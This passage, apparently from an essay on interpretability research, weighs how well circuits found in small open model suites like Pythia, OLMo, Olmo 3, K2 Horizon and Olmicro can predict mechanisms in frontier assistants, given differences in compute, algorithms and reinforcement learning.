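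The 10²⁶ figure is an upper limit for most Claude models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as writing that many models "used considerably less". Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The figure also includes training after pretraining, which the estimates in the table mostly leave out.

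Operation counts also leave out improvements in how well developers use those operations. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more computation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI's pretraining loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster. If better methods explain part of that acceleration, the gap between frontier models and the open suites is wider than the operation counts suggest.

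Small suites may also omit some of those methods for good reason. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes training methods that help little in small runs, or even harm them, but become more useful as computation grows. A developer choosing one recipe for models of up to 3B parameters would have little reason to include them. Extrapolating from such a suite would then predict how a larger model trained with the same recipe would work, but a frontier developer would have used a different one.

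### Differences that more computation doesn't remove

Pythia's training recipe wouldn't produce a current assistant even with a thousand times more computation, because it doesn't include reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Mechanisms for these abilities might reuse circuits from pretraining, but researchers can't learn how reinforcement learning changes them by studying the pretrained model alone.

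| Feature of current systems | Pythia | Closest open models for studying it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training | None | OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, with versions from successive stages | Only two sizes in Olmo 3 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | None | OLMo, K2 Horizon | Recipes vary between sizes |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | None | K2 Horizon 36B-A4B and 375B-A23B | The two models have different recipes |
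| Long context | 2,048 tokens | Olmicro, about 64,000 tokens | Most layers are recurrent |
| Difficult reasoning and agent tasks | At or near the floor | K2 Horizon's larger models | No closely matched smaller model for the flagship |

Companies publish few details of their architectures, so a given frontier system may lack some of these features. Each feature is still a specific reason why a Pythia circuit might fail to explain a larger system. For example, a head that finds the previous mention of a name among 2,000 tokens may be too imprecise when a much longer text contains hundreds of mentions.

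### How far the newer open models narrow the gap

Researchers can use Olmo 3 to follow a circuit through chat training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the public versions of the 7B model in order: the base model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations) and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and the final assistant. If a head that detects harmful requests is missing after fine-tuning but present after preference optimization, it must have formed during preference optimization.

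The 32B model has the same sequence of versions, but its chat versions belong to Olmo 3.1, an update Ai2 announced in December 2025, so its later training may differ from the 7B's. OLMo 2 is less capable but has versions from each of these stages at all four sizes, from 1B to 32B, which makes it better for testing whether chat training changes small and large models in the same way. Its 1B model also has a separate version from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks of whether answers are correct.

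K2 Horizon's 375B model, a large mixture of experts, narrows the gap to frontier systems in other ways. MBZUAI says it was built to compete with leading open-weight models on reasoning and agent tasks. Because its weights and checkpoints are open to inspection, outsiders can test whether a mechanism found in Pythia recurs in a much more capable model with a different architecture. It is less suitable for testing forecasts from smaller models, because none shares its training recipe, so a wrong prediction could be due to the difference in either size or training.

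No graded suite yet puts every size through the same reinforcement learning. Olmicro would be a good starting point for building one. Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each training stage and began the next with a new optimizer, so other groups can start later training from any pretraining checkpoint without continuing an unfinished stage. Later training can also help small models. In Ai2's experiments, it brought the 2.7B model to 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and to 35% on the harder AIME 2026. Ai2 didn't release those versions or the code for making them.

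With a suite like that, researchers could forecast how reinforcement learning changes a circuit in the 2.7B model from how it changes that circuit in the four smaller models. To explain how a frontier assistant reasons, someone with access to its weights would still have to find the circuit in that assistant and show that disabling it impairs the reasoning.
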